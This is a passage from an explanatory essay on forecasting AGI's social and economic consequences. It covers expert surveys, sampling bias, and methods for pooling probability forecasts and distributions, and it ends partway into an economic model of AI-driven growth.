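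**Estimate.** They answer the same four questions again in private.

| | First best guess | First 80% range | Second best guess | Second 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 80% | 72–84% | 78% | 68–84% |
| Goran | 55% | 33–77% | 70% | 50–82% |
| Hana | 81% | 73–85% | 79% | 70–84% |
| Ines | 78% | 65–84% | 76% | 64–84% |

**Aggregate.** The organisers average the second answers and get a best guess of about 76%, with a range of 63% to about 84%.

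The gap between the highest and lowest best guesses has shrunk from 26 points to 9. Much of that narrowing is an improvement, because Goran had misread the question. But the table would look the same if he had changed his guess because he was outnumbered, so the organisers should ask for a written reason with every change.

A Delphi round goes through the same stages in writing. Hana's correction would reach Goran as an unsigned comment in the next summary, perhaps weeks later, and he couldn't ask her a follow-up question. But the organisers can include hundreds of people in many time zones. For AGI's consequences, a sensible compromise is to work through the few most important questions with a small group, then fix whatever wording it misunderstood before sending the questions to a large group.

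### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six leading AI venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They got 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. In an earlier pilot, they had offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. Their emails described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about AI risk.

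For one question, respondents assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% probability among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example given of an extremely bad outcome. Of the respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave them at least 25%. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%.

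The most common view among respondents was that AI could turn out either well or badly, which headlines about optimistic or pessimistic researchers leave out. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% still gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance. Respondents disagreed about which speed of AI progress over the following five years would make them most optimistic. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. But 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

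Estimates of the chance of extreme harm have varied between surveys. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2% in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. They widened their sample from two venues to six between those surveys, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, since respondents from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the rest.

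These researchers answered in the year GPT-4 came out and had seen none of the models released since. But their survey is still the standard comparison, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* used it in November 2026.

### A panel that answers every month

LEAP began in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and adds prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons, whereas Grace and colleagues' respondents got the same reward whatever they wrote.

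In wave 8, in spring 2026, the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than it had predicted the summer before. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. On Nate Silver's scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

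The next two waves covered harms and then benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports wave 9, from May and June, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports wave 10, which closed on 7 July. In both, respondents forecast outcomes under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, which is more than LEAP's definition of AGI requires.

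| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die before its end. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, so AI accounts for most of the danger.

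The experts also expected rapid progress to raise growth in advanced economies to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% over the past two decades, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. They expected growth in developing countries to stay close to 6%. Some panellists argued that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, closing off developing countries' usual route out of poverty.

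The panel expected life satisfaction to change little in any scenario. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and most of the panel's medians for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6. Forecasters pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic had barely affected the figure. That is a good reason to expect little change in ordinary times, but nothing in the record resembles ten extra years of life and a doubling of growth. The panellists may have forecast so small a change only because they had no better guide than the trend.

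Each of these medians comes from a separate question, so possibly no panellist believes in the combined picture, in which people live to 95, grow rich, feel much the same and face a 10% risk of catastrophe.

### When two panels disagree

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study were much more pessimistic about the next few years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments add no new AI safeguards. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and cyberattack. Even assuming practical safeguards, they put all 24 risks above 5%.

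Much of the contrast with LEAP comes from how the Delphi defined "catastrophic": for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. LEAP's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 million people.

One LEAP question, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, allows a closer comparison. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031. This is lower than the Delphi's figure for dangerous capabilities alone, though it should be higher, because LEAP's question covers every way AI might cause such an event and has the same threshold for financial damage and a far lower one for deaths.

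The Delphi also counted harms that are hard to quantify, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Its organisers reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP's reported medians. The panel's membership may matter too. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi panel included risk and governance practitioners from large companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, whose work is to look for things that could go wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

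Three rounds of feedback didn't produce much agreement about priorities either. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that when the experts each named their top three concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, reached only 26.8%. This is a fairly good sign for the method, because if a Delphi always ended in consensus, the process itself would probably be creating the agreement.

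### Who declines

A 15% response rate leaves much unknown. If none of the 85% of AI researchers who didn't respond would have given extremely bad outcomes a 10% chance, the true share in the profession would be about 6% instead of 38%. If all of them would have, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but a smaller difference between respondents and nonrespondents would still matter. For example, if 23% of nonrespondents held that view, the true share would be 25%.

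Organisers can compare the people who answer a survey with those who don't. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents were more likely to be in universities than non-respondents and had published less influential work. They saw no worrying bias overall, and Grace and colleagues found no sign of bias that would change their results much. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but they mostly compare facts such as citations and employers, which may have little to do with what a person thinks about extinction.

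LEAP's organisers invited named people, so they know more about who stayed away. They got answers from 96 of the 881 policy staff on their full list (11%) but from only 57 of the 1,640 industry staff (3.5%). Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited and 8% of those who responded. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do most good and that has long worried about AI, made up 14% of the people invited and 28% of respondents. (The organisers used a broad definition, which took in anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.)

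Reweighting can correct this kind of imbalance. If a group is 14% of the people invited and 28% of respondents, each of its members should count for 0.14 / 0.28, or half a person, and everyone else for 0.86 / 0.72, or about 1.2. Suppose that respondents with Effective Altruism ties give a 20% chance of some disaster on average and the others give 5%. The plain average is 9.2% and the weighted one 7.1%. Murphy and colleagues used *raking*, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another until the panel resembles the invited group on all of them. They included age, experience, continent, Effective Altruism ties and work at a top laboratory, and the headline results barely changed.

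That is good evidence that these particular imbalances didn't produce the results, but it can't rule out differences within a group between those who answered and those who declined. After reweighting, each laboratory employee who answered counts as about two people. If the others declined because their research was going unusually well and they were too busy, giving their colleagues more weight won't recover what they would have said. Experts also drop out of the panel over time. The number completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, though by only 4% after that.

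Self-selection can have a large effect. The Harvard audience whose median estimate of the risk was about 50%, compared with the AI researchers' 5%, had come to a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports the audience's answers to a question that other groups had answered in the same words, which allows a cleaner comparison. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 poll and 70% of American voters in 2023. Opinion may have shifted by the time of the talk in March 2026, and few of the audience were undergraduates, but most of a gap that wide probably comes from who chose to attend.

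The study also suggests that a briefing can sway people who are new to the subject. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose to the 60–80% range. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and Soares and Kestin wrote the study. Still, newcomers' estimates rose by an average of 12 percentage points in an hour, so organisers who brief a panel of the public should have people on both sides of the argument check the material.

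### Interests and inside knowledge

People who work for AI companies, and often own shares in them, gain when others expect AI to transform the economy. In the survey of economists and other groups that a later section discusses, AI specialists forecast more growth from AI than any other group. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* attributes this partly to "talking your own book", an investors' phrase for praising what you already own.

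Experts outside industry also have something at stake. A policy researcher paid from a grant to study catastrophic risk has a reason to find the risk large, and a university scientist whose field is under threat of regulation has a reason to find it small. People also choose careers to fit their beliefs, so someone who thought AI likely to kill everyone might never have become an AI researcher, or might have become one to prevent it. Funding for the studies raises similar questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to Effective Altruism, helped fund LEAP. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi and reviewed its design, and IDM reports that two of the bank's staff sat on the panel. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis, and that anonymous answers reported only in aggregate limit the effect of any individual's interests.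 That is true of individual interests, but averaging the answers doesn't remove the effect of an interest that many panellists share.

The case for asking insiders anyway is that they know things others don't. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert forecast that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Before that survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic's staff must have had a good idea of what it could do before most of the panel did.

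If either interests or secrets strongly affected forecasts, those of LEAP's industry staff should differ noticeably from those of its economists, and on the whole they don't. This is a weak test, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of the five leading companies, and only a large difference would be detectable in a group that small.

Organisers can use insiders' knowledge without hiding their interests by asking every panellist to declare employers, shareholdings and grants, publishing each group's results separately, and checking whether the overall forecast changes when they drop one group. They can also give insiders more weight on forecasts of what models will do in the next year or two, where a laboratory's private information is most useful. That information is of very little use for forecasting American life expectancy in 2100, so an engineer at OpenAI has little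 advantage over other panellists on that question.

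## Pooling many forecasts into one

Three hypothetical experts estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Jun answers 1%, Kofi 10% and Lena 50%. Four common rules for combining these estimates give quite different forecasts.

| Rule | Formula | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 20.3% |
| Median | the middle answer | 10% |
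| Geometric mean of odds | (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) | 9.4% |
| Extremised geometric mean of odds | the pooled odds raised to a power above 1, here 2 | 1.1% |

An event with probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so Jun's odds are 1/99, Kofi's 1/9 and Lena's 1. Their product is 1/891, and its cube root is about 0.104. Dividing 0.104 by 1.104 converts these odds to a probability of 9.4%. Squaring 0.104 gives odds of 0.0108, or a probability of about 1.1%.

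### The mean, the median and the odds

The mean is correct if one of the three experts has the right picture of the world and nobody can tell which. Each expert then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the pooled forecast is the sum of a third of each answer, or 20.3%. This suits experts who hold rival theories. But high answers dominate the mean of small probabilities. Lena's answer accounts for 50 of the 61 percentage points being averaged here, and if she typed 50% because she had no idea, the pooled forecast mostly reflects her lack of knowledge.

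The median is the middle forecast. Lena could raise her answer to 99% and the median would stay at 10%, so it protects well against typos, jokes and exaggeration. Using the median also improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, as a later section describes. But its insensitivity to extreme answers is a drawback when a minority knows something the others don't, because if 51 experts say 1% and 49 say 90%, the median is still 1%.

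The geometric mean of odds treats the answers as noisy readings of one quantity, on a scale where the step from 1% to 10% is about as big as the step from 10% to 50%. Its main attraction is that when news multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. If an event triples everyone's odds, answers of 1%, 10% and 50% become 2.9%, 25% and 75%. Pooling the new answers gives 23.8%, and so does tripling the old pooled odds. With the mean of the probabilities, pooling the new answers gives 34%, while tripling the old pooled odds gives 43%.

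The geometric rule has two serious faults for questions about catastrophe. First, it gives a lot of influence to tiny probabilities, which depend heavily on the format of the question. If Jun changed his answer from 1% to one in a million, the mean would barely move, but the geometric pool would fall from 9.4% to 0.5%. A single answer of zero would make it zero. Second, the pooled probabilities for the parts of a risk may not add up to the pooled total. Suppose two experts each put the total risk at 10%, but one splits it into 1% for extinction and 9% for disempowerment and the other does the reverse. The geometric rule gives each part 3.1%, or about 6% in all, although both experts said 10%. The mean gives each part 5%, which adds up to 10%.

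The choice between the mean and the median matters in practice. For the question about future AI advances in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. Respondents in the lower half gave at most 5%, so those in the upper half averaged at least 27%. The 2022 survey had almost the same gap (15.7% and 5%), so the gap isn't peculiar to one sample.

Anyone describing what a typical AI researcher thinks should quote 5%. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention has a reason to start closer to 16%, because the worried researchers might be right. That person should also allow for careless answers, since if one respondent in ten typed 50% to mean "no idea", those answers contributed five of the sixteen percentage points.

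### Why an average of good forecasts is too timid

Suppose two forecasters begin at 50% on every question, and each then sees an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each answers either 80% or 20%, and both are perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, each clue favours the event by odds of 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the event happens 94% of the time. The average of their forecasts is only 80%, which is too close to 50% because averaging doesn't combine the evidence from the two clues.

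Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is miscalibrated. They correct this by applying a curve that moves the average closer to 0 or 1, with a shape fitted to past forecasts and outcomes.

A simpler remedy, *extremising*, moves the pooled forecast away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power *a*. In the example, squaring the odds of 4 gives 16, which is correct because the two forecasters had entirely separate evidence. If both had seen the same clue, the right power would be 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged. Real panels fall between these two cases, and organisers can estimate *a* if they have a few hundred settled questions of the same kind.

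Nobody has those for the consequences of AGI, and there is a worse problem. Moving away from 50% makes sense only if everyone would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. If they shared some other starting odds *b*, and their evidence is independent, the combined odds are

*b* × (o₁ / *b*) × (o₂ / *b*) × (o₃ / *b*)

If Jun, Kofi and Lena all started from 50%, their pooled forecast is 0.1%. If they started from 10%, it is 8%, and if they started from 1%, it is 92%. The last figure is so high because Jun would have found no evidence either way, while Kofi and Lena would each have found separate, strong evidence of danger. Extremising is a reasonable way to sharpen forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, but for extinction the answer would depend almost entirely on a starting point that nobody can justify.

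### Pooling whole distributions

Many forecasts are ranges instead of single probabilities. Jun, Kofi and Lena also forecast a rich country's growth rate in 2045, assuming AGI exists. Jun's best guess is 2%, with an 80% range of 1–3%. Kofi's is 4% (3–5%) and Lena's is 10% (8–12%).

The organisers can *average the quantiles*, taking the mean of the three 10% points, then of the three 50% points, and so on. Or they can use a *mixture*, taking the mean, for each growth rate, of the probabilities that the experts give to growth below that rate. If the experts' curves are bell-shaped, the two methods give very different results.

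| | 10% point | 50% point | 90% point | Chance of growth above 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged quantiles | 4.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Mixture | 1.6% | 4.0% | 10.8% | 30% |

The mixture, like the mean of probabilities, is right if one expert has the correct theory and nobody knows which. If all three experts instead share the same underlying view and each has shifted it slightly in one direction, averaging quantiles is right. Here, averaging quantiles produces a range that both Jun and Lena consider very unlikely.

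Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that averaging quantiles always gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, which produces a mixture, but gives a narrower distribution. On professional forecasts of American growth and inflation, averaged quantiles did better, both where the mixture was too wide and where it was too narrow. That is good evidence for averaging quantiles when forecasters mostly share a model of the economy and differ over details. It also supports the averaging in the previous section's example, where four experts had just talked through their differences. The mixture is the better default for forecasts of growth under AGI, because one economist may expect machines to automate research while another expects the last human tasks to hold back growth.

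Gneiting and Ranjan show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) that mixing forecasts tends to increase spread. This is a fault when the individual forecasts are calibrated, but experts' ranges are often too narrow, and the extra width may then partly correct for that. Gneiting and Ranjan also point out that the ideal is to combine the experts' information instead of their forecasts. Company secrets and experts' inability to say where their opinions come from usually prevent this, but experts can share some of their information in a discussion before they give their final answers.

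Mixtures can hide how a group is divided. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers about the date of HLMI and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2027. The average would be the same if every researcher thought HLMI by then was 10% likely, or if a tenth were sure of it and the rest had ruled it out. Grace and colleagues also published some of the individual curves, which helps readers tell these cases apart.

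### Weights earned on test questions

All these rules can give some experts more weight than others. In weather forecasting, the weights usually come from past forecasts and outcomes, although some forecasters use equal weights, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025). Roger Cooke's *classical model* sets weights without a long record of past forecasts. Experts answer the questions of interest along with about ten *seed questions* from their own field. The organisers already know the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them.

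For each question, an expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These create four bins, and for a calibrated expert the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If *sᵢ* is the actual share of truths in each bin, *pᵢ* the expected share and *N* the number of seed questions, the distance between the expert's record and perfection is

*D* = 2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

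The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a *D* at least as large as the expert's (from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). The *information score* measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, compared with a flat distribution over the whole plausible range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The organisers then combine the experts' distributions in a mixture with these weights.

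Suppose that on ten seed questions, the true answer falls in Jun's four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and in Lena's 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. His calibration score is 0.83 and hers is 0.002, because six of the ten true answers lay outside her 90% ranges. Even if her narrow ranges give her three times his information score, Jun gets more than 99% of the weight. The method often gives nearly all the weight to one or two people.

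Performance weighting always looks good on the questions used to set the weights, so it should be tested on other questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set weights on 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 studies and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, which made the performance-weighted pools about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, though their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. Robert Clemen had earlier run a test that held back one question at a time, and found no reliable advantage. Cooke's side replied that this procedure is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question on which an expert did badly raises that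 expert's weight in the pooled forecast for that question.

The wider literature on combining forecasts offers little support for complicated methods. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier finding that simple averages of yes-or-no forecasts seem to do at least as well as more complex methods. Performance weighting is probably useful as a check on equal weighting, but not as a replacement for it.

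Seed questions for AGI should cover each step from capability to use to effect. For capability, organisers could ask for METR's next time-horizon estimate. For use, they could ask what share of American firms will report using AI in the Census Bureau's next survey. For effect, they could ask for next year's productivity growth or the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. Questions about history, such as how long electric motors took to supply half of factory power, test whether an expert understands how technologies are adopted. But anyone with a chatbot can look up those answers, so questions about unpublished figures are safer.

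In this field, even good seed questions may not be independent tests of an expert. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. Some experts regard these misses as one large error, since AI's abilities tend to rise together. Cooke's calibration score treats ten seed questions as ten separate tests, but if all ten depend on the speed of AI progress, they are closer to one. An engineer who expects everything to go fast could then receive nearly all the weight on a question about employment in 2040 without having shown any knowledge of labour markets. Setting separate weights for each link would reduce this problem.

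### Three hundred experts who read the same things

Averaging works because one person's error cancels another's. Panellists who study the same charts, read the same newsletters and hear the same company announcements will often be wrong in the same direction, and those errors don't cancel. If *n* experts are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

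*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With 300 experts and *r* = 0.3, this is 300 / 90.7, or about 3.3. Ten such experts already count as 2.7, and a million would still count as only 3.3, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters on ordinary questions. The correlations could easily be higher for AGI, since nobody has seen its consequences and everyone reasons from the same few facts. A large sample therefore makes a survey look more accurate than it is. Grace and colleagues' confidence interval for their pooled forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but they explain that this was because a larger sample had made them surer of what researchers think. The narrower interval is not evidence that the researchers are right.

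Recruiting different kinds of forecasters helps more than recruiting more of the same kind. Suppose a large panel is half AI researchers and half economists, and errors correlate at 0.3 within each profession but at 0.1 between them. The effective number of independent forecasters is then 5, compared with 3.3 for a large panel from one profession. But the professions on LEAP gave such similar answers that errors may be correlated almost as strongly between professions as within them.

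Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, set out an older identity that measures the benefit of disagreement exactly:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the mean

If no catastrophe happens, the three experts' squared errors average 0.087. The disagreement term is 0.045, so the squared error of their mean forecast is about 0.041. The mean forecast's squared error can never exceed the experts' average squared error, but it can easily exceed that of the best expert, in this case Jun, whose squared error is 0.0001.

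### AI systems on the panel

The best AI systems caught up with top human forecasters on ordinary questions sooner than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own benchmark. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

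The benchmark result has drawn two objections. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute is comparing improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the half of the benchmark drawn from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the market price. By August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. On those questions, two forecasters could look equally skilled because both stayed close to the price.

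A live contest avoids the first objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points a question. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot in 2026.

None of this shows that AI systems can forecast the consequences of AGI decades ahead, especially as they tend to underestimate AI progress, as people do. Asking a model to assume fast progress has not fixed this. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the model then raises all its AI-related estimates without really working out the implications.

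Pooling several AI systems also helps much less than their number suggests. Spiro put 568 settled questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. By the formula above, the three count as about 1.2 forecasters. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes. These models are old now, but Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting startup Mantic found that newer ones also made very similar predictions. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best combination lowered its score by 1.7 points, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but its forecasts were less like the others'.

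Pool members need to be accurate as well as different, because weak ones can make a pool less accurate. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten top bots did about equally well and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. In a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that pooling the best human with the best model did worse than using the model alone. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than market prices, yet averaging its forecasts with those prices was more accurate than the prices alone, so its forecasts must have contained information that the prices did not.

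Whether AI would improve an expert panel's forecast therefore depends on how strongly its errors correlate with the experts'. An AI system about as accurate as one expert, added to the large panel with *r* = 0.3, would not improve the pooled forecast at any weight if its errors also correlated with the experts' at 0.3. If that correlation were 0.1, the best weight for the AI would be 18%, and the effective number would rise from 3.3 to 3.8. Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of AGI's consequences, but models learn from what people write, including what AI researchers write about AGI, so 0.3 seems more likely than 0.1.

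Human forecasts could also duplicate AI ones, if panellists ask a chatbot before they answer. Spiro looked for this among Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT came out and found no clear sign of it, though the study would not have detected a small effect. Organisers can ask panellists to answer once before consulting AI and once after. They can also publish the AI forecasts separately, as Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does, showing expert, community and AI forecasts side by side. If they want a single pooled number, they should combine the AI forecasts first and give the result one modest weight, so that a dozen similar models don't count as a dozen independent forecasters.

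## Economic models of what AGI would do

In the previous section's example, Jun, Kofi and Lena expected a rich country with AGI to grow by 2%, 4% and 10% a year. An economic model can show what each of them would have to believe about AI to arrive at that number, which pooling can't do. Economists' estimates are much further apart. Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. In other models the world economy grows by 30% a year, the usual threshold for *explosive growth*. At that rate it would double every two to three years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*.

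Most of these models have the same parts. Their results differ because the modelers disagree about how much of the economy's work AI will take over, whether that work includes research, and how much the remaining human work will slow everything else.

### Adding up the savings

Acemoglu's method, *task-based accounting*, treats the economy as a list of tasks and adds up what AI saves on each. It relies on Hulten's theorem: when costs change only a little, a saving on one task raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving times the task's share of total spending. The toy model in the first section worked the same way. Productivity here means *total factor productivity* (TFP), the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

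For all tasks together, the formula is

TFP gain = share of work AI could affect × share of that work where using AI pays × saving on labour costs × labour's share of costs

The MIT Stone Center's interactive page *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the numbers behind Acemoglu's estimate. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of the economy's work, that using it would be cost-effective for 23% of that work within ten years, and that it would cut labour costs there by 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of such work.

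0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

The formula gives a productivity gain of 0.66% after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into it in 2024 and got 6.8%, about ten times as much.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of it where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
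| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

Changing any single input does not raise the estimate above 2%. The estimates differ tenfold because the inputs are multiplied together, so two economists who disagree moderately on each one reach very different results.

The formula also limits how large the gain can be. If AI could do all work, were always profitable to use and cut labour costs to nothing, the gain would equal labour's share of costs, roughly 60%. Spread over ten years, that is less than 5% a year, so no choice of inputs can produce growth of 30% a year. Hulten's theorem doesn't cover changes that large, and the formula leaves out machines that build more machines and AI that does research.

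Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI he expected this decade, so his result is not a forecast for AGI. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a recent essay of his, he expected AI to be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks by the end of the 2020s. Based on how electricity and computers had spread, he thought firms would automate about a quarter of those tasks, or about 5% of all work, within ten years.

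Acemoglu has barely revised these numbers. In June, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave his ten-year productivity figure as roughly 0.55%. In October, Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reported that he still expected AI to add about 1.5% to GDP over a decade. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also buy more equipment. He called the estimate behind the GDP figure "no more than a guesstimate". He concedes models have improved faster than he expected, but says the forecast is holding because few applications are easy for firms to adopt.

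So far the evidence doesn't contradict him. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that AI's effects on overall productivity still appear small. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for those tasks about 10% of the time. Multiplying these gives 1.4% of all work, which is consistent with a path to 5% by 2034 but also with much faster paths. Korinek and colleagues use the same starting point for a scenario in which AI does 30% of all work by 2030, and their scenarios hardly diverge before 2027.

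*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out research, the channel that could matter most. It argues that even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. This criticism matters little for a forecast that ends in 2034 if AI stays as limited as Acemoglu expects, but it is decisive for forecasts of AGI's effects.

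### When output buys ideas

A rich country can buy more machines but not more people, so the number of researchers grows slowly no matter how fast output rises. If AI can do research, that limit disappears. The country can then spend some of its output on chips, and AI running on those chips produces ideas that raise output, which allows it to buy more chips.

A simple model shows when this loop runs away. Let output depend on ideas, machines and people:

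output = ideas × machines^*a* × people^(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, about 0.4 in the United States. If the country saves a steady share of its income, machines grow in step with output, and 1% more ideas eventually raises output by 1 / (1 − *a*) per cent. Let *r* be the eventual percentage gain in ideas from 1% more research effort. It is below 1 because ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use 0.35, based on earlier measurements. (In their model ideas raise only the productivity of labour. Here, for simplicity, they raise all output.)

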